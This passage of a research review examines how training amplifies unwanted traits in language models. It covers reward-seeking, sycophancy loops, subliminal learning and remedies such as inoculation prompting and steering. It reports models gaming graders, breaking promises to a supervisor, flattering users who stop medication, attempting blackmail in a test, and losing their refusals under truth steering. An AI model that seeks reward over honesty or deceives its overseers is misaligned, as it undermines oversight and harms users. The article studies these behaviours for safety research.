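A model that flattered users in 2% of its answers would then flatter them in 54%. Doubling β to 0.2 would limit the figure to about 13%. No judge asked for a model that flatters people half the time. The judges saw only two answers at a time, and most would probably dislike such a model if they saw many of its answers in a row.

OpenAI gave the Nerdy reward only under the Nerdy prompt, whereas a general reward model scores answers on every subject. If judges preferred flattering comments on users' poems, the reward model may also score an answer higher if it praises a user's plan to stop taking prescribed medicine, although no judge compared answers about medicine. The reward itself would then have generalised from poems to medicine, and the language model would learn to flatter users who ask about medicine even if it learned each subject separately.

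In principle, a developer can find the comparisons responsible. In September 2026, Ai2, the institute that develops Olmo, described how the interpretability company Goodfire used the institute's open training data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. Goodfire then tested targeted fixes that preserved the broader gains from training. Outside researchers can't repeat this for GPT-4o, because OpenAI has not published its preference data.

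### Aiming for the grader

RL may also encourage reward-seeking, which is a more general strategy than the goblin and flattery habits. Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, measure it by how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, the scorer of a test or a monitor that checks the model in use.

Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model that always skips difficult tests may be following a narrow rule without representing a grader at all, while a reward-seeker may behave well as long as it predicts that good behaviour earns reward.

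Højmark and colleagues published several transcripts, including one from a late stage of OpenAI's o3 RL run. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray metadata revealed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should produce an even number and answered "4". The researchers picked such examples for their clarity, so they do not show how often this happens.

Reading a model's reasoning is an unreliable way to detect reward-seeking. In tests designed to detect it, two checkpoints from the o3 run wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. Telling the model in the prompt what the grader prefers does not work well either, because a capable model may recognise the test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote code in the style that users preferred.

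Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model to change its beliefs, as they explain in a shorter article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. In one version, the belief was about two ways of writing a loop in Python, the list comprehension and the ordinary for-loop.

1. Write a set of synthetic news articles, textbooks and papers according to which the grader rewards list comprehensions, while OpenAI's leadership wants for-loops.
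2. Write a matching set with the preferences swapped.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often they use list comprehensions.

The result is the grader gap:

$$\text{gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here f is a feature such as list comprehensions. G_f and D_{¬f} mean that, according to the documents, the grader prefers f and the developer prefers the alternative. If the first copy uses list comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer to the same extent would have a gap of −40 points.

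The second copy is necessary because a single copy might write more list comprehensions simply from reading so much about them, or from inferring that users want them. Both sets of documents discuss both styles, so these effects should largely cancel out.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to be sycophantic towards the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version had its largest gap in favour of the authority it was trained to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. That version's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned to hack less thoroughly.

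They then applied the method to several checkpoints from the o3 run, which was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding tests and three features of coding style, tended to grow as RL went on, though more strongly on some tests than on others. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and a fictional EU regulation, changed comparatively little. Those gaps should have grown as well if later checkpoints had merely learned more from the documents.

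Coding style has little bearing on safety, so the team also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not complete its task without the tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

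| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted the grader would reward, and this was often explicit in its written reasoning. The result was similar in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

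The 87% is close to the rate at which the late checkpoint broke its promise before it read any documents, so the documents about a task-focused grader did not make it less honest. This is possibly because RL had already led the model to expect such a grader. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made both copies more honest, which is another reason to look at the gap between the two rates instead of either rate alone.

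Reward-seeking is probably hard to train away. A model that correctly guesses what the grader wants earns the same reward as one that shares the developer's aims, so training doesn't favor either one. Punishing a reward-seeking model when it is caught breaking a promise may teach it only that this grader dislikes broken promises. A good score on a safety test is also weaker evidence of safety if the model is a reward-seeker, because it may behave well only when it believes that someone is scoring it.

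The honesty result comes from comparing two checkpoints from a single run, and users never received either one. When vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, as described earlier, the effect did not appear.

The difference could be real, since Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase with the amount of RL and with a model's awareness of its situation, and Olmo 3 may have had too little of either. A gap near zero can also arise if the documents fail to change what a model believes, so any replication has to rule that out first. vigji has published the code, documents, fine-tuned parameters and every test output, so other researchers can check the result.

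## Do traits grow when models learn from model output?

Language models now write some of the text that later models learn from. Developers reuse it deliberately, as OpenAI did in the goblin case, and also collect it from websites where people have posted it. The fear is that a trait could grow each time a new model learns from the last one's text. For example, if a model flatters its users slightly more than people would, the next model could learn to flatter slightly more again, and after enough generations most answers would be flattery.

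Repeated training on model output makes a trait grow only if imperfect copying consistently increases the trait from one generation to the next. Suppose a model flatters in 2% of its answers. If each generation multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.2, the rate reaches 11% after ten generations and 44% after twenty. If each generation multiplies the odds by 0.8, the rate falls to 0.2% after ten. With perfect copying, it stays at 2%.

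### Early theory and evidence

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how far such a loop can go if people keep adding data of their own. In each round, people contribute m new examples and the latest model contributes k, and a new model trains on everything collected so far. Let δ be the most that one round of training can add to a bias in its data. Suppose the model's outputs settle at an excess bias B over the human data. The human examples have no excess, so the mixture has an excess of Bk/(m + k), and training adds at most δ to that:

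$$B \le \frac{k}{m+k}\,B + \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad B \le \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

With four model examples for every human one, the excess never exceeds 5δ, however many rounds there are. With equal numbers the limit is 2δ, and if people add no examples there is no limit. The result assumes that δ does not increase as the dataset grows.

The size of δ depends on how the model picks its outputs. Always choosing the most likely output makes a majority larger, as a low temperature does, while sampling in proportion to the model's probabilities keeps δ small.

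Taori and Hashimoto saw both patterns. In the photograph collection with the cooking pictures, they studied activities in which about 70% of the people were women. Their first classifier labeled 90% of the people as women, and after 16 rounds with mostly model-made labels, the share was 97%. They also had GPT-2 complete sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, with the model generating 80% of each round's new text. When they sampled from the model's more likely tokens, 14.5% of completions were toxic both at the start and after 13 rounds. When they searched for the most likely completion, toxicity fell to 11.5%, but the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7.

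In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that GPT-2's right-leaning bias increased as they repeatedly trained it on political documents it had written. The bias grew even when they took steps against model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that can follow repeated training on model output.

### Seven traits over many generations

Roe and colleagues tested newer models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and more traits. The seven traits were a mystical manner ("bliss"), superstitious optimism ("lucky"), hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment in the form of risky financial advice.

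The experiment began with a model fine-tuned on a small set of examples of one trait. This seed model answered open-ended questions, and a fresh copy of the original model was trained on its answers. Each copy's answers then became the training data for the next copy. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's replies to 12 test questions for the trait and for coherence, both on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the trait score rose at least 15 points above the seed model's at the fourth cycle or later.

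| Method | Traits tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers to questions | All seven | Mostly level or fading, with growth in isolated settings |
| Training on free-form documents | Bliss, misalignment, Nvidia | Growth in 12 of 270 trials |
| DPO, restarting from the original model | Lucky, bliss, misalignment, misanthropy | Mostly no growth |
| DPO, continuing from the previous model | The same four | Strong growth for bliss, moderate for misanthropy, minimal for misalignment; lucky grew in many settings |

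The threshold is suited to detecting large changes. A trait that rose by two points per cycle would not meet it until the eighth cycle, and a run whose seed model scored above 85 could never meet it. But some runs lasted 20 cycles, and in these bliss persisted without growing.

When SFT caused a trait to grow, small changes to the setup could stop the growth. The lucky trait grew when the seed set had 24 examples and each later model learned from 30 or 40 answers. With 26 seed examples, its score fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. The bliss trait stayed roughly level with 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle.

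Chance in small samples could explain much of this. If a model shows a trait in half of its answers, the trait may easily appear in 33% to 67% of a sample of 30, but will nearly always appear in 47% to 53% of a sample of 1,000. The next model learns from whatever share its sample contains. Traits probably also fade because each new copy starts from the original model, which seldom shows them, and a few dozen examples may raise them only part of the way to the predecessor's level.

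Roe and colleagues reran the settings in which SFT had caused growth, changing only the random seeds. With the same seed model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs. When they also retrained the seed model, it grew in 1 of 170. The second result overstates how fragile the effect is, because many of the retrained seed models never acquired the trait properly. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples raised the seed model's score from about 5 to about 40, so a slightly less effective training run could leave the seed model without a trait to amplify.

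The 12 cases of growth in document training also depended on the amount of data. In one model with 32 billion parameters, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per cycle but not with 50. Some of these cases recurred with other batch sizes and learning rates, so they were not all accidents. Because the researchers chose the grid of settings for the 270 trials, 12 in 270 does not estimate how often traits would grow in a developer's own training.

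### Why continued preference training is different

In the DPO experiments, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. Each round therefore rewarded whatever made the latest model different from the original, including the trait.

Let D_j be the difference in the trait's log-odds between model j and the original, and suppose that one round of DPO moves a model by c times the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. Then

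$$D_j = (1+c)\,D_{j-1} \;\text{ if training continues}, \qquad D_j = c\,D_{j-1} \;\text{ if it restarts}$$

With c = 0.5, five rounds of continued training multiply the difference by 7.6, while five restarted rounds shrink it to 3% of its initial value. Restarting prevents growth only while c is below 1, so heavy training in each round could still make the difference grow. Roe and colleagues saw some growth in restarted runs that combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, but it stopped after the second cycle, which this simple model doesn't predict.

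They conclude that amplification most likely comes from continual post-training, but traits grew reliably only when each round both continued from the previous model and favoured the newer model's answers. Without those preferences, they found no significant growth from continued document training, and continued SFT on hopelessness gave much the same results as restarted SFT.

The experiment assumed that preference, since no person chose between the answers. A developer that keeps updating a model on users' ratings could create something similar if users reward the trait. Roe and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a natural candidate, but it was not among the four traits they tested with DPO.

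### Growth and loss of coherence

When traits grew under SFT or document training, the answers usually got worse. One model with the "lucky" trait reached nearly the maximum score with replies that were mostly lucky emojis. Models with growing hopelessness repeated "I'm sorry" or echoed the question. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural safeguard, because a developer would notice such a model and readers would have little use for its text.

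Some SFT models, however, remained fluent as their sycophancy grew, even while praising users for stopping medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. Under continued DPO, coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. The number of plausible next tokens also tended to rise with the trait, so these models had not settled on a single stock reply. Roe and colleagues consider this the most worrying setting because a model can become much more biased and still seem to work.

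The models' traits were also easy to notice, and none was hallucination or abuse. Each model learned from at most about a thousand examples, far fewer than a developer would use, and all the models came from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied a subtler trait with more data. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 short biographies written by people, then for five rounds on biographies the model wrote. In the test, the model read a biography and chose which of two similar professions the person had, such as nurse or physician. The gap score measures how much the model's accuracy differed between men and women in the same profession.

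In one version, the model continued biographies from their first 30 tokens. In the other, it saw three human biographies and wrote a new one. After each round, the researchers either continued training the same model or started again from an earlier one.

| Round | Continuations, same model | Continuations, restarted | New biographies, same model | New biographies, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
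| 0 (human data) | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 17.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 14.2 | 15.6 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 18.3 | 13.9 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 17.9 | 13.5 | 18.9 |

After the first round, the gap had widened in all four versions, but scores on a general knowledge test had barely changed. Bias can therefore increase before a developer sees other damage. The evidence that bias compounds over rounds is weaker. In the restarted continuations, nearly all of the increase came in the first round. In the third version, the gap returned almost to its starting value, but by then the model's score on the knowledge test was no better than guessing. Restarting helped with continuations but not with new biographies.

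Sampling temperature may help explain why a stereotype grew whereas rarer traits faded. Proskurina and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.9, which multiplies the log-odds of a two-way choice by 1.11, making the likelier option even more likely. If each model otherwise imitated the previous one perfectly, a 70% majority would grow to 81% over five generations, and a 10% minority would shrink to 2.4%. Nobody has tested how much this effect contributed.

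Faults can also accumulate in training questions that models write themselves. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) studied reasoning models trained on their own problems and found that invalid problems became more common over successive rounds. Keeping only problems on which the model's answers agreed, a filter meant to improve the data, raised the invalid share further.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

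A trait can pass from one model to another through text that never mentions it. Alex Cloud and others described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Hughes (2026) covered the study for Live Science in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reporting that models could pick up violent tendencies from data with no reference to violence.

The standard experiment uses a harmless trait:

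1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. Discard any reply that contains anything except numbers.
3. Fine-tune a second copy of the same model, the student, on the numbers without telling it about cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names cats more than it did before. The teacher and student usually need to share a base model, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the base model's by a small change Δ. Its outputs on a list of numbers then differ by about JΔ, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A student that starts from the base model and takes one small step to reduce the squared difference changes its parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this and the teacher's change is

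$$\langle \Delta,\; \eta J^{\top}J\Delta\rangle = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. The argument fails if the student starts from a different base model than the teacher, because their parameters don't correspond. It also doesn't guarantee that the trait will appear in the student's answers.

In practice, traits often don't grow when models learn from model output. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the rank of the LoRA update, which sets how many parameters it adds. They trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using Qwen's default system prompt, and then tested it under three prompts. Before training, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers.

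| LoRA rank | Same prompt as in training | No system prompt | Prompt naming ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% | 16.8% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 15.5% |

Nief and colleagues found a strong effect only at middle ranks and under the training prompt. It disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters, and they found no effect in Llama 3.1. But Cloud and others had reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public, so "artifact" may be too strong a word for those models. Nief's team also shares members with the team that studied seven traits, so the two sceptical results are not fully independent.

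A student model may pick up a topic from its teacher more than the teacher's attitude to it. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, compared teachers that loved cats with teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers named cats in 42% of their answers and students of the cat-hating teachers in 39%, up from 8% for the original model. The attitude mattered more for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers when their teacher loved it but only 3% when their teacher hated it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's trait can also make related traits more common in the student, especially early in training.

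Subliminal learning is evidence that traits can pass from one model to another, but not that they grow over generations. The student went from naming cats 8% of the time to 42% after training on numbers that never mentioned them. But a teacher instructed to love cats presumably names them nearly every time, so the student shows the trait less strongly than its teacher. For the trait to grow over generations, students would have to show it more than their teachers do, and none of these experiments found that. Developers who train on model output still face a risk, because removing every visible example of a trait may not stop it from passing to a student with the same base model as the teacher.

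### When a model scores itself

A loop can also form within one training run if the model supplies its own reward. Li (2026) warns in *Co-RL* that training only on such feedback can reinforce existing biases and make a model's answers more alike. In Zhong's small exploratory experiment from October 2026, described earlier, 60 runs of one model drifted to different personas.

The prompts were mostly about the model itself, including its welfare and moral dilemmas. Before RL, the model always identified itself as Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and denied having feelings. After 600 steps of RL, models from different runs identified themselves as Llama-3 or the "Guardian Angel of China", and many claimed to have feelings or consciousness. One had learned to say that its answer deserved full marks.

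The model from each run mostly gave consistent answers to different questions, so each had something like a persona. But the runs did not all change the model in the same direction, and the starting model showed no sign of several of these personas. Self-scoring seems able to magnify small chance variations early in a run as well as existing tendencies. Zhong also found that many of the trained models answered "Yes" to almost any question, so some of their claims to have feelings may only reflect a tendency to agree.

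## What reduces amplification, and at what cost?

Some of the remedies above address a single known cause. Self-distillation and a final batch of known facts protect old knowledge, a reward for abstaining discourages guessing, and restarting each generation from the original model usually stops a trait from building up. OpenAI could remove the reward for creature words once the company had found it. Developers also need remedies for faults they have not yet noticed or traced. These remedies act on the training data, the prompts, the objective or the model's internal activity, and most also weaken something the developer wanted.

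### Cleaning the data before training

Faults are easiest to deal with before training, but reading a dataset often doesn't reveal what a model will learn from it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could predict this. Given a model, a dataset and a failure such as sycophancy or deception, their forecaster estimates the chance that fine-tuning will make the failure significantly more common, and by a larger margin than harmless fine-tuning would. The benchmark has over 5,000 forecasting questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. To find the answers, the team fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions about each failure, each with one misaligned option.

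Leading language models did poorly when simply asked for a forecast, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.65 (0.5 is guessing). The team's own system reached 0.80. It works in three steps:

1. A language-model agent searches the dataset, reads 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples and reports any corrupting patterns.
2. A language model reads the report and scores how consistently the data pushes towards each failure. The highest of these scores also serves as a measure of how broadly the data might corrupt a model.
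3. A logistic regression combines these two scores with how often the failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs and how often the target model already shows it.

The test was demanding because the regression had seen neither the datasets nor the models, and the models were stronger than those it had learned from. The system was right only 69.7% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad outcomes. In the original test set, about 22% of outcomes were bad. If the system were equally accurate on both kinds of outcome, 39% of its warnings on that set would be correct, and 11% of the cases it did not flag would still turn out badly. The system can therefore help decide which datasets to examine first, but it is not accurate enough to use for approving a dataset.

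Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to clean data. In each round, a classifier uses the forecast to check every example and removes those that show a predicted failure. This repeats until no predicted risk is higher than it is for harmless data. They tested the method on 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public chat dataset, all of which had passed content moderation. On the multiple-choice test, fine-tuning on data cleaned this way added the least misalignment in all four models, though in one it tied with cleaning by a classifier that had no forecasts. Results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of examples at random.

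The benefit was also unclear in conversation. The team used Petri, an automatic auditing tool, to question GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning. The model's score for concerning behaviour rose by 0.09 with forecast-guided cleaning, 0.12 with the ordinary classifier and 0.13 with no cleaning, but the error ranges for forecast-guided cleaning and no cleaning overlapped.

Filtering can also fail when the filter finds the right examples. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had received only SFT after pretraining. Unlike other models, it tended to become confused about the date and to attempt blackmail in a contrived test. Both traits came largely from the teacher, the model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed the traits, but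 deleting the prompts did not.

This may be because the teacher's remaining answers still carried the traits, while the replacements showed the model different behaviour. Engels and Nanda say that nobody yet knows which features of the data let behaviours survive filtering. A developer may therefore need to rewrite answers as well as delete them, but a new teacher used for the rewriting can introduce its own traits. If a filter misses a few bad examples, they also remain among many clean ones, and homeopathic learning can make a fault stronger in that kind of mixture.

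### Asking for the fault during training

Inoculation prompting keeps the flawed training examples but changes the instruction that precedes them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added a system prompt instructing the model to show the unwanted trait, fine-tuned as usual, and then removed the prompt. Wichers and others also introduced the method that year.

In a simple demonstration, GPT-4.1 learned from maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it both habits. When every training example began with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals, though it learned them less well than without the instruction. A small Qwen model did not have this problem.

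Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. Using a training prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant removed almost all of the broad misalignment in all three cases. The models still showed the narrow behaviour they had been trained on, even without the prompt. This is a success if the developer wants that behaviour, as with tastes in music, but the model trained on insecure code still writes insecure code.

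Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *Inoculation Adapters* that Anthropic found inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in production RL. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, preventing the hacking and giving the model varied safety training also worked in Anthropic's study.

The persona account may explain why asking for a fault would limit its spread, because the prompt already accounts for the flaw and leaves little for training to change. In the earlier example, the malicious character began with a weight of 1%. One flawed answer raised the probability that this character was the writer to 23%, so training pushed its score up in proportion to the difference, 0.22. If an inoculation prompt raises the character's weight to 99% before the model processes the answer, the same answer raises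 the probability only to 99.97%, and the push is proportional to about 0.01.

Two of Tan and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. In the one on insecure code, a prompt worked only if it described the fault. A similarly worded prompt about writing code that didn't mention errors did not help. In the other, they taught a Qwen model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them.

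The main weakness of inoculation prompting is that it can tie a fault to a kind of prompt instead of removing it. Riché and colleagues found that the fault returned under prompts that shared keywords with the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or even negated it. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code could still draw out broad misalignment. Clean data can also strengthen the link between an inoculation prompt and the fault, an effect called homeopathic learning. In RL, the prompt also affects which answers the model tries, so a prompt that asks for cheating can lead the model to explore more ways to cheat.

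### Penalising change and adding safe examples

A KL penalty can limit how far training on one subject changes a model's answers on others. For SFT, the developer adds a KL term to the loss, as in self-distillation, and computes it on neutral requests.

Riché and colleagues compared this with other remedies in nine experiments on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each training set taught both a wanted trait and an unwanted one. In one, the examples gave reckless advice about extreme sports in French, and the researchers wanted the model to answer in French on all subjects without becoming misaligned. This design exposes remedies that appear to work only because they stop the model from learning or generalising.

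The KL penalty did worse overall than the three other existing remedies in the comparison, even though the researchers chose the best of three penalty strengths for each experiment. A rough calculation shows how the penalty can be much larger for a harmless trait than for misalignment. Suppose the original model answers neutral requests in French once in 10,000 times and gives misaligned answers equally rarely. Counting only whether each trait appears, a model that always answers in French has a KL divergence of log(10,000), or 9.2, while a model that gives misaligned answers 5% of the time has a divergence of 0.26. The divergence for French is 35 times as large because French appears in every answer.

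The penalty is more suitable when the developer wants the model to learn something narrow, such as more about one subject, because the developer then loses little by keeping the model's other answers the same. With self-distillation, for example, the model still learned nearly all of the new facts.

In RL, the KL penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, also restrains good and bad behaviour alike. For example, a fault with a reward advantage of 3β rises from 1% to 16.9% at the optimum, and a useful behaviour with an advantage of 5β rises from 1% to 60.0%. If the developer doubles β and keeps the rewards the same, the fault falls to 4.3%, but the useful behaviour falls to 11.0%.

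Developers can mix safe examples into the fine-tuning data instead of penalising change. Larger shares of safe examples can further reduce the model's accuracy on its main task, as Shi and colleagues found with unanswerable problems. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, mixing in ordinary chat data hid the misalignment caused by insecure code, but a coding cue brought it back. The regression from the work on homeopathic learning suggests including the cue in the safe examples too, so that the model also sees the cue without the misaligned behaviour.

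### Rewarding good behaviour

If a trait rewarded in one setting can spread to others, developers can try to make good traits spread. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI with 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model wrote difficult conversations that called for these traits in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering. It also wrote criteria for scoring the answers. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical trial that the assistant cited earlier is real, and a good answer withdraws the claim.

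These conversations replaced 5% of an ordinary RL mixture. The researchers compared the resulting model with one that received the same amount of RL on the ordinary mixture alone. The model trained on good traits did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of safety, honesty and health advice, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Its scores were significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on three, in the statistical sense.

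In a stricter test, all the added conversations were about health, yet the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On coding tasks that could not be solved honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Another run kept the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, and produced no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations. The improvement therefore came from the reward, not the subject matter.

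The added training raised the refusal rate from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. The extra refusals do not explain all of the improvement, because the model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only requests that neither model refused. They found no loss of ability in science, mathematics or programming.

A model that had learned to please graders would also do well on such evaluations. Jagadeesh and colleagues addressed part of this concern with 16 evaluations based on real user data, and the model did better on 14 of them. The average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 for the whole set of evaluations. If the model recognised when it was being tested, that could explain some of the difference, but so could the choice of evaluations.

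The researchers then fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice. Its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had received no RL. This comparison can't separate the effect of rewarding good traits from that of a large amount of RL of any kind.

OpenAI did not release its conversations, so outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly. For *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) wrote their own conversations and used them to train GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, for 100 steps with 512 rollouts per step. The model improved on fields left out of the training and on separate alignment tests, and it became more resistant to prompts that asked it to play a harmful persona. Results were much weaker on two other open models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their conversations were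 not good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models have less room to improve. If they are right about the conversations, a developer would need better training material for each stronger model.

### Supplying the fault inside the network

Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and others proposed in 2025, applies the idea behind inoculation to a model's internal activity. The developer extracts a persona vector for the unwanted trait, adds it to the model's activity throughout fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The vector already makes the model show the trait during training, so fine-tuning puts less pressure on the model's parameters to shift toward it.

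A one-line model shows both the idea and a risk. Let t be the strength of the trait in the training data, a the strength that the vector supplies and w the strength that the parameters learn. Training minimises

$$(t - a - w)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = t - a$$

After the developer removes the vector, only w remains. If t is 1 and a is 0.8, fine-tuning leaves a trait of strength 0.2 instead of 1. But if only 30% of the examples show the trait, and the model can't tell in advance which ones, the average strength is 0.3, so w is −0.5 and fine-tuning pushes the parameters against the trait. A model steered towards flattery during fine-tuning could then become needlessly harsh.

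In Riché and colleagues' nine experiments, preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave the best trade-offs among the existing remedies. A fourth remedy, concept ablation, did somewhat worse on average. It removes the unwanted direction from the model's activity during training, much as Nadaf did.

Steering outperformed prompting most clearly for traits that a prompt could not produce. Three experiments tested this by training a safety-trained model on hate speech, a model on a cipher it did not know, and a base model that followed instructions poorly on flattery. A safety-trained model refuses to write hate speech even when told to, so an inoculation prompt doesn't produce the trait during training, and the prompt failed to stop the model from learning it. Prompting was among the weakest remedies across the three experiments, while steering worked well in two.

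Riché and colleagues' own method, the inoculation adapter, worked well in all three. They train a small LoRA module on examples of only the unwanted trait. Then they attach it with its parameters frozen, train a second module on the real task, and discard the first. This requires extra bad examples and another training run. The basic version taught less of the wanted trait than steering or prompting did. A more flexible version taught about as much as ordinary fine-tuning, but more prompts unexpectedly brought the unwanted trait back. Averaged over the nine experiments, the adapters had the best trade-offs, although the confidence intervals are too wide to show how much better they are.

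### Fewer falsehoods, weaker refusals

Changing a model's internal activity to fix one fault can worsen another if both depend on the same parts of the network. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) tested two published methods for making models more truthful by adjusting a trained model's internal activity. Both methods raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

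To study the connection, the researchers fine-tuned the model on wrong answers in a way that produced a single "hallucination" direction. They then steered the model along or against that direction. The table shows its accuracy on TruthfulQA and the share of harmful requests, drawn from two collections, that it answered unsafely.

| Steering | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe answers, AdvBench | Unsafe answers, StrongReject |
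|---|---|---|---|
| Towards hallucination (1) | 10.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Towards truth (2) | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Towards truth (3) | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| Towards truth (5) | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Mild steering did little harm, but it raised accuracy by only about one point. Larger gains in accuracy came with a collapse in refusals. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the collapse, since accuracy kept rising.

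Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible. Each attention component contains many heads, which gather information from the text separately. The researchers disabled one head h at a time and measured how much the log-probability of a right and a wrong answer fell:

$$C_h = \big[\log P(\text{wrong}) - \log P_{-h}(\text{wrong})\big] - \big[\log P(\text{right}) - \log P_{-h}(\text{right})\big]$$

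A positive C means the head supports the wrong answer. The researchers used the same method, with refusals and harmful answers, to find heads that support refusing. Many heads appeared in both groups. When the researchers disabled shared heads, the model complied with far more harmful requests.

Their remedy protects refusals during fine-tuning. They use a sparse autoencoder to separate refusal features from hallucination features in the shared heads. At each training step, they remove the part of the update g that lies in the space S of refusal features:

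$$g^{\perp} = g - \Pi_S(g)$$

One method for reducing unsafe answers after fine-tuning lowers accuracy slightly and requires a trained autoencoder for the model. Llama fine-tuned with LoRA on harmless common-sense questions gave unsafe answers to 2.9% of AdvBench requests without the method and 0.6% with it, while average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 76.4% to 75.1%. When 10% of the training examples were harmful, the method lowered the unsafe rate from 55.2% to 4.0%, and accuracy fell from 75.4% to 73.6%.

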